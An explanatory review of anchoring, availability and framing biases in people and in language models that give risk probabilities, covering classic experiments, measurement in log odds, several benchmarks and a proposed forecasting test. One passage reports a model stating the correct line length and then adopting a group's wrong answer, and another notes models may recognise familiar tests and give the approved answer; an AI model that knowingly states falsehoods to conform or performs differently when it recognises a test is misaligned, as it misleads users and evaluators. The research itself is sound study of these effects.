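# Anchoring, availability and framing biases in language models that estimate risk

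## What are anchoring, availability and framing, and how does a language model give a probability?

A large language model is a program that continues text. People now use these programs to estimate how likely it is that a ceasefire will hold, a valve will fail or a security alert will be worth waking someone for. A payments company might ask a model for the chance of a serious outage next month. Earlier in the prompt, an unrelated paragraph from the staff newsletter mentions that 80% of employees have filled in a travel survey. If the model answers 5% without that paragraph and 12% with it, the number has moved the estimate towards 80%. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the number an anchor.

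Availability and framing could distort the same answer. Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For a model, the nearest equivalent is how prominent the examples are in its training text or prompt, so a long, dramatic account of a rival's collapse might raise its estimate by more than one extra case warrants. A framing effect occurs when equivalent wordings of the same facts produce different answers. The company might ask for the chance that the service stays up all month and get 88%, then ask for the chance of an outage and get 5%, although the two should total 100%.

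### Three experiments on people

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen a 10, and 45 among people who had seen a 65. The anchors differed by 55 points and the median estimates by 20, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.36 (20 divided by 55). Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

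People can also produce an anchor themselves, from a partial calculation. In the same article, one group of school students had five seconds to estimate 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1, and another group had five seconds to estimate the same product written in ascending order. The median guesses were 2,250 and 512, while the right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there. They applied the same reasoning to risk assessment. A complex system fails if any essential part fails, and people who start from the small chance that one part fails tend to underestimate the chance that the whole system fails. With twenty independent parts, each with a 1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 18%.

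Classic research on availability used causes of death. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people in Oregon about 41 causes of death in the United States. In one experiment, 74 respondents estimated the yearly deaths from each cause and put accidents about level with all diseases together, although disease killed 15 times as many people. One group's average estimate was 863 deaths a year from floods and 769 from asthma; the true figures were 205 and 1,886. The researchers attributed such errors partly to how often people hear about a kind of death and how easily they remember or picture it. However, Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, found a reliable overestimation of dramatic deaths in the 1978 data but not in later replications.

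Drama explained only some of the errors, because respondents also overestimated rare causes in general and underestimated common ones. The same group guessed 379 deaths from botulism (there were 2) and 25,900 from heart disease (there were 738,000). An anchor may also have affected the estimates. The researchers had given every respondent one true figure as a reference, 50,000 road deaths for some and 1,000 electrocutions for others, and those given the larger figure made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. In a further experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues told people about the biases and asked them to avoid them, but this did not help.

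The standard demonstration of framing is the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 read the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people would die for certain or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of them chose the certain option. The wording changed the students' decisions, but because both versions stated the same probabilities, the experiment did not test whether wording also changes the probabilities people estimate.

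### How well the human findings replicate

Anchoring of the wheel-of-fortune kind, where people compare a quantity with the anchor before estimating it, is one of the more reliable effects in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations between high-anchor and low-anchor groups. The difference remains large after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. In a 2014 project, researchers asked people in 36 samples to estimate four quantities, including the height of Mount Everest, after seeing a number that was far too high or too low. Every sample showed the effect on all four quantities. The project also replicated the disease problem, with an effect about half the original size.

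Anchoring is weak when the anchor is incidental, meaning a number that is merely present and that nobody compares with the answer. In 2008 Critcher and Gilovich asked 207 people to predict what share of a new phone's sales would come from the United States. The average was 58.1% when the phone was named P97 and 51.9% when it was named P17. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with 6,826 people, using sales in the participants' own region, and found averages of 49.87% and 48.98%, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks and colleagues, 2020) also found no effect in three studies, although ordinary anchoring was strong in the same work. The meta-analysis also reports weaker or absent effects for incidental anchors, for random numbers, and for anchors on a different dimension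 from the answer, such as a weight before a price.

In the payments company example, the travel-survey figure is an incidental anchor, because nobody asked the model whether the chance of an outage is above or below 80%. The better evidence on people gives little reason to think that such a number would sway a person. If it sways a model, the model has a weakness that people mostly lack, and experimenters who use only the compare-then-estimate procedure could miss it.

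### From training text to a stated percentage

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text, most of it by human writers. The finished model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "the chance of an outage is", it may assign 0.3 to the token "5" and 0.2 to the token "10". These are the probabilities that each token comes next, not estimates of the chance of an outage. Software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step, so the same question can produce 5% on one run and 10% on the next.

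Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on sample answers, human ratings of its replies and tasks with checkable results. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. It can also change how readily the model hedges, rounds or settles on 50%. When the company asks its question, the model may write out some reasoning before it answers "5%", and the answer then depends partly on that reasoning. A forecasting system may also search for news and add the articles to the prompt before the model answers.

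An anchor can come from the user's prompt, a retrieved article that happens to contain a percentage, or the model's own reasoning, where an early rough figure could have the same effect as the students' half-finished multiplication. The most obvious source of availability bias is the training text. Lichtenstein's team counted deaths reported in newspapers and found homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, although suicide was the more common cause of death. Pachur confirmed that news media overrepresent dramatic risks in every dataset with coverage figures. A model trained on such text learns from a skewed sample, and a news search can add more skewed coverage. Framing could have an effect because "outage" and "uptime" occur in different kinds of documents, and because human raters may reward a more cautious reply when the question sounds alarming. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)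 also identifies human writing and training on human feedback as sources of bias. Only experiments can show which of these possible routes matter in a given model.

Researchers usually get a probability from a language model by asking for it, and they call the reply verbalised confidence. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), for instance, the model predicts "Yes" or "No" and then rates the likelihood from 1, "extremely unlikely", to 10, "extremely likely". The alternative is to calculate a confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, which requires access to the model's internal output. The same paper takes the mean of these probabilities, whereas *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a method that multiplies them. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.85 by the mean and 0.72 by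 the product.

Researchers disagree about which measure of a model's confidence to trust. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one earlier comparison that favours verbalised confidence, one that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and one that favours neither and instead looks at how often repeated answers agree. It finds that the measuring procedure can change which measure does better, even when the answers stay the same. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that verbalised confidence can do better for models tuned by reinforcement learning. It also distinguishes asking for a prediction and confidence together from asking for the confidence in a second step.

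*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives evidence that a model's stated confidence is not simply its token probability put into words. The researchers intervened on the model's internal state at the last position before the answer, which directly generates the answer's first token. If stated confidence were a readout of token probabilities, this should have changed it, but it did not. The internal signal that did affect stated confidence arose after the answer, consistent with a check of how well the answer fits the question. The experiment studied confidence in an answer already given. In a forecast the percentage is itself the answer, so the mechanism may differ. Either way, a stated probability is generated text, and anything else in the prompt can influence it.

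### Expressing and scoring a probability

Showing that a bias has made a forecast worse requires a standard for comparison. The simplest is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen, regardless of the details of a particular case. If the payment service had a serious outage in 3 of the last 60 months, the base rate is 5% a month.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with outcomes coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast of an outage scores 0.04 if there is no outage and 0.64 if there is one. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20 of every 100 events they put at 20% happen. A forecaster who gives the 5% base rate every month may be perfectly calibrated but never warn of an outage.

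Probabilities of rare events should be compared in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. On this scale, a move from 0.1% to 1% covers 2.3 units, from −6.9 to −4.6, while a move from 50% to 50.9%, which is equally large in percentage points, covers 0.04. If the true chance is 0.1%, forecasting 1% adds only about 0.00008 to the average Brier score, but a company using that forecast to decide whether to pay for a second data centre would be overestimating the risk tenfold. A rating from 1 to 10 cannot distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

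### "Human-like" errors and their causes

Researchers often describe a model's errors as human-like. In both people and models, estimates rise after a high anchor and fall after a low one. This similarity does not identify the cause, and the cause of anchoring is disputed even in people. One account, insufficient adjustment, holds that people start at the anchor and stop moving away from it too soon. Another, selective accessibility, holds that considering the anchor as a possible answer brings to mind facts that agree with it. If adjustment is insufficient, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor, but Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, argue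 from eye movements that both processes operate.

A model could produce the same pattern in other ways. It might reproduce people's anchored estimates from its training text. It might give weight to any recent number in the prompt, whatever the number refers to. Or it might treat the number as a hint, since people seldom put figures in a question for no reason. Incidental anchors should have almost no effect if the model is imitating people, but a larger effect if it gives weight to any recent number. Comparing people and models is therefore informative where the two differ.

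Evidence from inside the models is thin so far. Huang and colleagues looked for internal directions that correspond to biased answering in two 2024 models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They found such directions in both, but those in one model were almost unrelated to those in the other (a mean cosine similarity of 0.01, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated). This is weak evidence that the biases have different causes, because separately trained networks share no common coordinates and a value near zero is expected anyway. Shifting the models' internal states along these directions reduced bias at similar rates in both, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of shared functional organisation. If they are right, the two models resemble each other, but this is not evidence that either resembles a person.

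## How can a bias be told apart from sensible use of information?

A model may be right to move its estimate towards a number in the prompt. Suppose the payments company's model puts the chance of an outage next month at 5%, and is then given the information that a rival with the same equipment has had an outage in 12% of months. The model should raise its estimate, because the rival's record is evidence. If the 12% came from a random-number generator, the same rise would be a mistake. Because the answer looks the same in both cases, an experimenter has to control how much evidence the number provides as well as measure how far the estimate moves.

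### Measuring the pull

The standard measure comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. A calibration group first estimated a set of uncertain quantities with no anchor, and the researchers took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as their low and high anchors. Other participants compared each quantity with one of the anchors before estimating it. The anchoring index is

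(estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

One question was about the length of the Mississippi. The median estimate was 300 miles after an anchor of 70 and 1,500 miles after an anchor of 2,000, so the index is 1,200 divided by 1,930, or 0.62.

For probabilities, and above all for small ones, the same ratio is more useful in log odds. If L(p) stands for the log odds of p, the index becomes

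[L(estimate after high anchor) − L(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [L(high anchor) − L(low anchor)].

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) makes a similar change for quantities with no upper limit, using the natural logarithms of the estimates and anchors.

Suppose the model reads 0.1% and answers 0.5%, and in a separate conversation reads 10% and answers 2%. In percentage points, the estimates differ by 1.5 and the anchors by 9.9, which gives an index of 0.15. In log odds, the estimates are −5.29 and −3.89 and the anchors are −6.91 and −2.20, so the index is 1.40 divided by 4.71, or 0.30. The stated risk is four times higher after the higher anchor, even though an index of 0.15 looks like a weak effect. If an outage would cost $10 million, the expected loss rises from $50,000 to $200,000 a month. A backup system at $100,000 a month would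 therefore seem worth buying only after the 10% anchor.

Answers of 0% and 100% become infinite when converted to log odds, so experimenters usually replace them with values just inside those limits. The choice of replacement value matters for rare events. In an experiment on base rates, Jhang limited all answers to between 0.5% and 99.5% before converting them. This did little harm because the correct answers lay between about 8% and 87%. In the outage example, the same rule would hide any effect the low anchor had below 0.5%.

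### Why a test needs answers without an anchor

The index compares two anchored answers, so it cannot show which anchor did the work. Choplin and Tawney (2010), in *Mathematically Modeling Anchoring Effects*, treat an anchored estimate as a weighted average:

estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × unanchored estimate.

If both anchors receive the same weight w, subtracting the low answer from the high one cancels the unanchored estimate, and the anchoring index equals w. In the outage example, a weight of 0.30 in log odds implies that the model would have answered about 1% with no anchor. If it answers 0.5% without one, the weights are not equal, because the 0.1% anchor had no effect and the 10% anchor had a weight of 0.45.

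This baseline is awkward to get from people because a first numerical answer can anchor the next. Choplin and Tawney asked 160 passengers on Chicago trains to mark the height of the Sears Tower on a drawing before showing half of them an anchor. They used the other half to convert marks into feet, and estimated a weight of 0.47. With a language model, the experimenter can ask again in a new conversation, where the prompt doesn't include the earlier answer.

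*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) used a baseline of this kind to test 20 models in 200 management scenarios. In the anchoring test, the control prompt asks a manager what share of a budget to allocate, with options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, for example, 87%. The comparison shows whether the extra question changes the answer, but the prompt doesn't explain where the 87% came from, so a model could reasonably take it as a hint about what the company expects. Steps of ten points are also far too coarse for estimating the probability of rare events.

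### The same number, random or reliable

People also take such hints. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, point out that participants may use an anchor because they assume the experimenter would not have mentioned a pointless number. They therefore define anchoring in terms of uninformative numbers. In one study they describe, participants considered a number derived from their own phone number before estimating the year of Attila the Hun's defeat. Any effect of such a number on the estimate is clearly a bias.

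People who are told that a number is random may still treat it as informative. In one of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, participants who thought a random anchor was informative showed a larger anchoring effect than those who thought it uninformative, but in another they showed a smaller one. In both experiments, participants who called the anchor uninformative still moved towards it.

Jhang's design tests the label directly. It uses 50 factual questions, 30 of them from an existing collection called SynAnchors, with anchors set at one and a half times the true value and at the true value divided by one and a half. The same two numbers appear once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as figures from a "reliable reference source". Subtracting the index for random anchors from the index for reliable ones gives a measure of how much the model distinguishes between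 them. (AnchorBench, another test set, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.)

If a model has an index of 0.05 for random numbers and 0.50 for reliable ones, it is responding to the source. If both are 0.50, the label makes no difference and the model is anchoring. Two zeros are harder to interpret. The model may be failing to use good evidence, but Jhang notes that a model that can already answer correctly can reasonably disregard both anchors, so the difference between the indices measures sensitivity to the source, not accuracy. The right index is zero for random numbers, but for reliable ones it depends on how accurate the model would be without them and how good the source is.

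### Known facts and invented quantities

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, examined the role of knowledge with PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. Each experiment has a textbook version and an invented version with the same structure. The invented anchoring experiment uses made-up commodities instead of general-knowledge quantities. The prompt either names the experiment, such as a study of anchoring bias, or presents it as a routine task. Bose also varied a one-sentence personality description (agreeable, sceptical or none) and ran every combination with 20 random seeds. The released data contain 41,904 model calls. Bose tested conformity on three models and everything else on one, gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025.

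On known facts, the median anchoring index was 0.00 in every combination of label and personality, so the model gave the answer it had learned. On invented quantities, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. Bose's comparison figure for people is 0.49. Naming the experiment made little difference. With no personality description, the index on invented quantities was 0.95 without the name and 1.01 with it.

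Bose gives equal weight to two readings. One is that the model anchors severely whenever it lacks knowledge. The other is that the model's answer was arguably rational, because the anchor was the only information in the prompt about a commodity that does not exist. Chapman and Johnson's point about hints supports the second reading. A person who had never heard of a commodity and was asked whether it costs more or less than $40 might well guess something near $40.

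The rational explanation does not fully justify an index of 1, because even an invented commodity belongs to a familiar category, and a careful estimator would give some weight to what things in that category usually cost. Typical prices seem to have had some influence on the model, since in 3 to 4% of the invented cases it gave an estimate many orders of magnitude above an implausibly small anchor. To test the rational explanation, an experimenter would have to label the number as random. If the model still returned that number, the explanation would fail.

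Neither result transfers directly to forecasting. A model that estimates the chance of a ceasefire doesn't have the answer, but it has some information about the war and about how long ceasefires usually last. PsyAgentBench covers only questions on which the model has full information or none. Bose writes that separating bias from rational use of information requires questions on which the model has varying amounts of partial information, but had not yet run them.

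### Models that have read about the experiments

The textbook versions have a further problem, which researchers call contamination. Models' training data contains many descriptions of the wheel of fortune and the disease problem, along with their results. A model may therefore appear biased because it repeats the published result or imitates the participants. If it instead recognises the test and gives the approved answer, a real bias may go undetected.

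Bose's other experiments suggest that naming an experiment can produce the effect. The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B with no personality description. The framing figure is the share choosing the certain option under the gain wording minus the share under the loss wording. Conformity is the share of answers that follow a unanimous, obviously wrong group. Sunk cost is the extra willingness to continue a failing project because of money already spent.

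| Effect in Bose | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Framing and conformity effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In some conforming answers, the model stated the correct line length and then gave the group's wrong answer. This looks more like role-playing than misjudgement, although Bose cautions that the name may simply act as an instruction. Anchoring did not depend on the name, so role-playing is a poor explanation for it in this model.

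The invented versions help to detect recall of the textbook case. When the prompt named the conformity experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, followed the group in 46% of textbook trials but only 4% of invented ones. Recall of the famous line-length task would produce such a drop. In gpt-oss-120B, however, the framing effect was stronger on invented content, so it can't come from reciting the textbook figure. The model may still have learned that people generally choose differently when the wording changes. The framing comparison also uses only one textbook scenario and one invented one.

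Contamination may also explain some reassuring results. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic tests on the latest commercial models and found that they no longer made the errors earlier studies had reported. The paper suggests that newer models may be better at recognising familiar problems. If so, good performance on the disease problem is little evidence of how a model would answer an unfamiliar question with the same structure.

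Few researchers check for this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies compared models with people on new scenarios. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a simple check. The researchers gave a model a published paper's reference and main claim, but not its data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged the paper as possibly contaminated if the answer fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the published result. A close answer can be a lucky guess, but it is still a reason for suspicion. A wrong answer doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that can't recall the figure may still know what the experiment is supposed to show.

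### Noise, wording and the experimenter's choices

Two runs can give different answers even when the anchor has no effect. Suppose repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds, and the anchors are 3 units apart. With one answer per anchor, the standard error of the index is about 0.24, so an index of 0.3 could easily be noise. With ten answers per anchor, the standard error falls to about 0.07. Repeating one question does not show that the result holds for other questions. Bose also warns against treating thousands of calls as thousands of independent observations.

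Prompt wording can affect results as much as sampling does. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested eight biases in 45 models with more than 2.8 million responses. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases by up to 14.9%, but made one worse by up to 8.8%. Bose describes a study by Pagliaro that tested eleven biases in eight models and found that differences in prompt wording were the main source of uncertainty for most of the biases. An experimenter who uses only one wording cannot tell whether a result is due to the model or to that wording.

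*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a conclusion about anchoring. Vaccaro combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three system prompts, three anchor distances and five questions. The anchor appeared in a comparison question, embedded in the text or as an incidental number, and the analysis either included or excluded outliers. These choices give 2,430 defensible specifications. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Vaccaro gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for people. One researcher could pick three models from different families and report consistent human-like anchoring, while another could report none.

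Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor. The range also overstates how arbitrary the results are. The two outlier rules apply to the same answers, so there are 1,215 experimental conditions, not 2,430. Some of the variation is probably informative too, since a comparison question and an incidental number have different effects on people and may well on models. Still, a single index from one model and one prompt is weak evidence, and so is a set of three that someone chose after seeing the results.

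Vaccaro proposes preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, prompts and planned analysis before collecting data. Horton and colleagues had objected that this has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the problem, because it lets a researcher try dozens of versions and report only one. Publishing the final code does not solve this, because it omits the versions the researcher discarded.

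### A minimal test for a forecaster

Questions about past events are a poor test of a forecaster, because the model may know what happened. Asking it to pretend not to know is unreliable. Jhang cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found limitations in such simulated ignorance. Questions that nobody can answer yet avoid this problem. They also test the model when it has partial knowledge, a condition missing from PsyAgentBench. The following procedure combines the controls described above. Its quantities are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

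1. Collect about 100 questions that will resolve within a few months, including some about rare events. Turn off web search, or supply the same saved articles in every condition, so that the added number is the only difference.

2. Ask each question without an added number, ten times in separate conversations, and take the median. Let the model answer with decimals.

3. Place the anchors at equal distances on either side of that median in log odds. With a distance of 1.5, a median of 2% gives anchors of about 0.5% and 8%.

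4. Present each anchor once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a reliable source's estimate. With the unanchored question, this makes five conditions. Use at least three wordings of each and ten answers per wording, or 150 calls per question. One wording can ask for the chance that the event will not happen, which also allows a check that the probabilities add up.

5. Before collecting the main data, publish the exact model version, settings, prompts and number of earlier trials, along with the rules for outliers and for answers of 0% or 100%. Count refusals separately. Bose's software at first recorded refusals in another experiment as unreadable answers, because it did not recognise curly apostrophes, and this concealed the main finding.

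6. Calculate the log-odds index for each question, separately for random and reliable anchors. Report the median and spread across questions, and the results for every wording and model. Calculate the margin of error from the number of questions, not the number of calls.

7. When the questions resolve, compare the Brier scores of the unanchored forecasts with those made after random numbers, to see whether the anchors made the forecasts worse. Leave out the forecasts made after the "reliable" figures. The experimenter invented those figures, so a model that trusted them would lose accuracy for following what it had every reason to think was good evidence.

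## How far do irrelevant numbers move a model's estimates, and why?

Most experiments on anchoring in language models use factual questions with numerical answers, such as the number of fjords in Norway. On these questions, anchors shift the estimates of small models a lot but have little effect on the best recent models. However, recent models can often recall the answers, so these results may be weak evidence about forecasting, where the answer does not exist yet.

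### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

In an early study, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun tested OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, all now several generations old. According to Jhang, their main result was that anchoring persisted in the stronger models even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to ignore the anchor.

Some of the anchors in that study were relevant. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* that Lou and Sun used facts and expert opinions as hints. A model that moves towards an expert's figure may be using evidence sensibly, and a stronger model might do so more consistently. In simulated price negotiations, Takenami and colleagues observed less anchoring in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This result is similarly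 hard to interpret, because a seller's opening price is also a clue to what the seller will accept.

AnchorBench, which Borjigin and colleagues published in August 2026, tests fourteen models with both plausible and irrelevant anchors. It inserts the anchors into the prompt in several ways.

### SynAnchors and the slot machine

Huang and colleagues (not the group behind *CogBias*) created SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions for measuring anchoring. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drafted questions from human examples. Human annotators then looked up the true values and kept questions that common models could not already answer.

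In 60 of the questions, the model first has to answer whether the true value is higher or lower than a given number, such as 2,500 for the Norwegian fjords. It then answers the question itself in the same conversation. The other 40 open with an unrelated statement. In one prompt, a statement that a slot machine stopped on 114 comes before a question about the weight of a pelican in kilograms. Such incidental anchors have little or no effect on people.

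The researchers collected 100 answers to each version of each question. For the comparison questions, they calculated an anchoring index from the median answers and counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For the slot-machine questions, they measured the average relative change from the answer given without the statement and set the threshold at 20%. The table shows eight of the eleven models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

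| Model | Index after a comparison | Questions anchored | Change after a slot-machine number | Questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 62% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.61 | 63% | 23% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 23% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 27% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 16% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 11% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 11% | 15% |
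| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 0.32 | 33% | 8% | 5% |

Larger models and reasoning models generally show smaller effects, but size does not always predict the effect. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had a lower index after comparisons than GPT-4o-mini. The decline is steepest for the slot machine, which affected 27 of the 40 questions in Llama-3.2-1B and two in Qwen3. Comparison questions still anchored even the two reasoning models on about a third of the questions. The prompt gives no source for a number such as 2,500, so part of that remaining effect may be a reasonable response to an apparent hint. The reasoning models' results, unlike those of the smallest models, resemble the human pattern, in which comparisons have a strong effect and incidental numbers a weak one.

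The slot-machine figures measure how much an estimate changes, whether or not it moves towards the anchor, so they pick up any disturbance from the extra sentence. Suppose a model's estimate of a pelican's weight rises from 7 kg to 8.4 kg when the prompt mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114. That is a 20% change, but the estimate has moved only 1.4 of the 107 kg between 7 and 114, so the anchor's weight is about 0.01. An estimate of 5.6 kg would also count as a 20% change, although it moves away from the anchor. Huang and colleagues also ignored the sign of the index after comparison questions, so movements towards and away from the anchors did not cancel out. For budget reasons, they collected only 30 answers per question from Qwen3, which makes a real effect harder to detect and may partly explain the model's low figures.

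### Recent models and a random-number generator

Jhang ran the random-number questions on newer models in October and November 2026. The prompt asks whether the answer is higher or lower than the random number, and then asks for an estimate. Because the anchors are 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, they differ by a factor of 2.25, and an index on Jhang's logarithmic scale converts easily into a ratio:

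estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor = 2.25^index.

Jhang ran Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model from Alibaba, with reasoning off, and its mean index was 0.946. Its estimates were typically 2.15 times as high after the high anchor as after the low one, so it nearly copied the random numbers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also from 2025, had an index of 0.039, meaning its estimates were about 3% higher after the high anchor. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. Because gpt-oss-120b is fifteen times the size of Qwen3-8B and reasoned before it answered, we can't tell from comparing them whether size, reasoning or knowledge made the difference.

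Jhang fixed the hypotheses in advance and treated an index of 0.10 as the smallest effect of interest. At that level, the high-anchor estimate is about 8% above the low-anchor one. Formal tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b did not find an index reliably above zero, though Jhang points out that this does not establish that the effect is absent. Jhang did not formally test Qwen3-8B, so its index only describes the results on these questions, but an index that close to 1 is hard to attribute to noise.

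GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Jhang ran at a low and a high reasoning setting, did not get formal anchoring tests either. Jhang first tried ten development questions on every model and found that these two already knew the answers, so the plan required their anchoring results to be reported as descriptions rather than hypothesis tests. If a model remembers the answer, an index of zero reflects its memory, and the model could still copy the irrelevant number on a question it cannot answer.

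More than half of Jhang's questions came from SynAnchors, whose makers had picked them because models did not know the answers. About a year later, leading models could answer such questions. Anchoring scores on any fixed set of factual questions will fall as models learn more facts, even if the models get no better at ignoring irrelevant numbers.

### What this leaves unknown about forecasts

A model with a low anchoring index on factual questions may still have a high one on other tasks. The estimates of gpt-oss-120b barely moved on Jhang's factual questions, but the model nearly copied the anchors for PsyAgentBench's invented commodities. However, PsyAgentBench did not label its anchors as random.

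Forecasting relies on partial knowledge, so it falls between recalling known facts and estimating invented quantities. Jhang's main anchoring experiment has no questions of this kind, and its quantities are not probabilities. If GPT-6.1 Sol were estimating a probability of 2%, an anchoring index of 0.04 would be harmless, but an index of 0.9 would make the forecast useless. The results on factual questions don't show which value is closer to the model's actual index on forecasts.

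A smaller pilot in the same study provides somewhat closer evidence. GPT-4o-mini calculated a combined percentage for two groups after seeing a high or low irrelevant number. When it gave its answer as five weighted estimates, the high-anchor and low-anchor results differed by 3.27 percentage points, a modest effect on a probability scale. However, the pilot used only four problems and a 2024 model, and the right answer could be calculated from the prompt.

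The other experiment tested judgements that no model could look up. Jhang wrote 32 everyday decisions and asked models for the probability that one option was better for the person involved. Some prompts labelled one option as the current arrangement and said that the label had been assigned at random. Others included advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. The advice changed the answers by more than five percentage points in every model. The random labels had small average effects in several models, but no formal test confirmed any of them. This suggests that some models can discount information they are told is random, even when they have no known fact to rely on. However, a model that ignores a random label might still copy a random number.

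### Confidence, accuracy and the direction of the anchor

Being confident in a wrong answer can protect a model from anchoring as well as knowing the right one. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, examined this with three versions each of a Llama and a Qwen model, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The base version had only been pretrained, the instruction-tuned version had also learned to follow requests, and the distilled version had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

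The researchers took 50 factual questions from a collection of anchoring studies on people. One asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The prompt either starts with the question or first states that a slot machine stopped on 64 or on 79. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of nine fixed answers, rather than having the model write its own. For the Gandhi question, these answers run from 64 to 79. They define the model's confidence as the highest of the nine probabilities when there is no anchor.

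They then measure how much probability moves when the slot machine is added:

total variation distance = ½ × the sum of the absolute changes in probability across the nine answers.

If an anchor lowers the probability of the answer 76 from 0.6 to 0.4, raises that of 79 from 0.1 to 0.3 and leaves the rest unchanged, the distance is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the model's probability has moved from one answer to the other.

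Across the six models, the anchor shifted less probability when the model had been more confident before seeing it. Each one-standard-deviation increase in confidence was associated with a distance that was 0.037 smaller, or 0.052 smaller in an analysis that allowed for differences between models and questions. Once the researchers accounted for confidence, accuracy made no detectable difference. For example, the slot machine's number would tend to shift the probabilities about as little for a model that assigned nearly all its probability to Gandhi dying at 76 as for one that assigned it to the correct age, 78. The main results also held when the researchers expanded the test to 99 questions.

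Part of this relationship may be simple arithmetic. Suppose an anchor always adds 1 to the log odds of the answer that matches it. If the model gave that answer a 50% chance, the probability rises to 73%, a gain of 23 percentage points. If the model was confident in a different answer and gave this one only 5%, the probability rises to 12.5%, a gain of 7.5 points. A confident model could therefore resist anchors more without being able to judge when a cue is useful.

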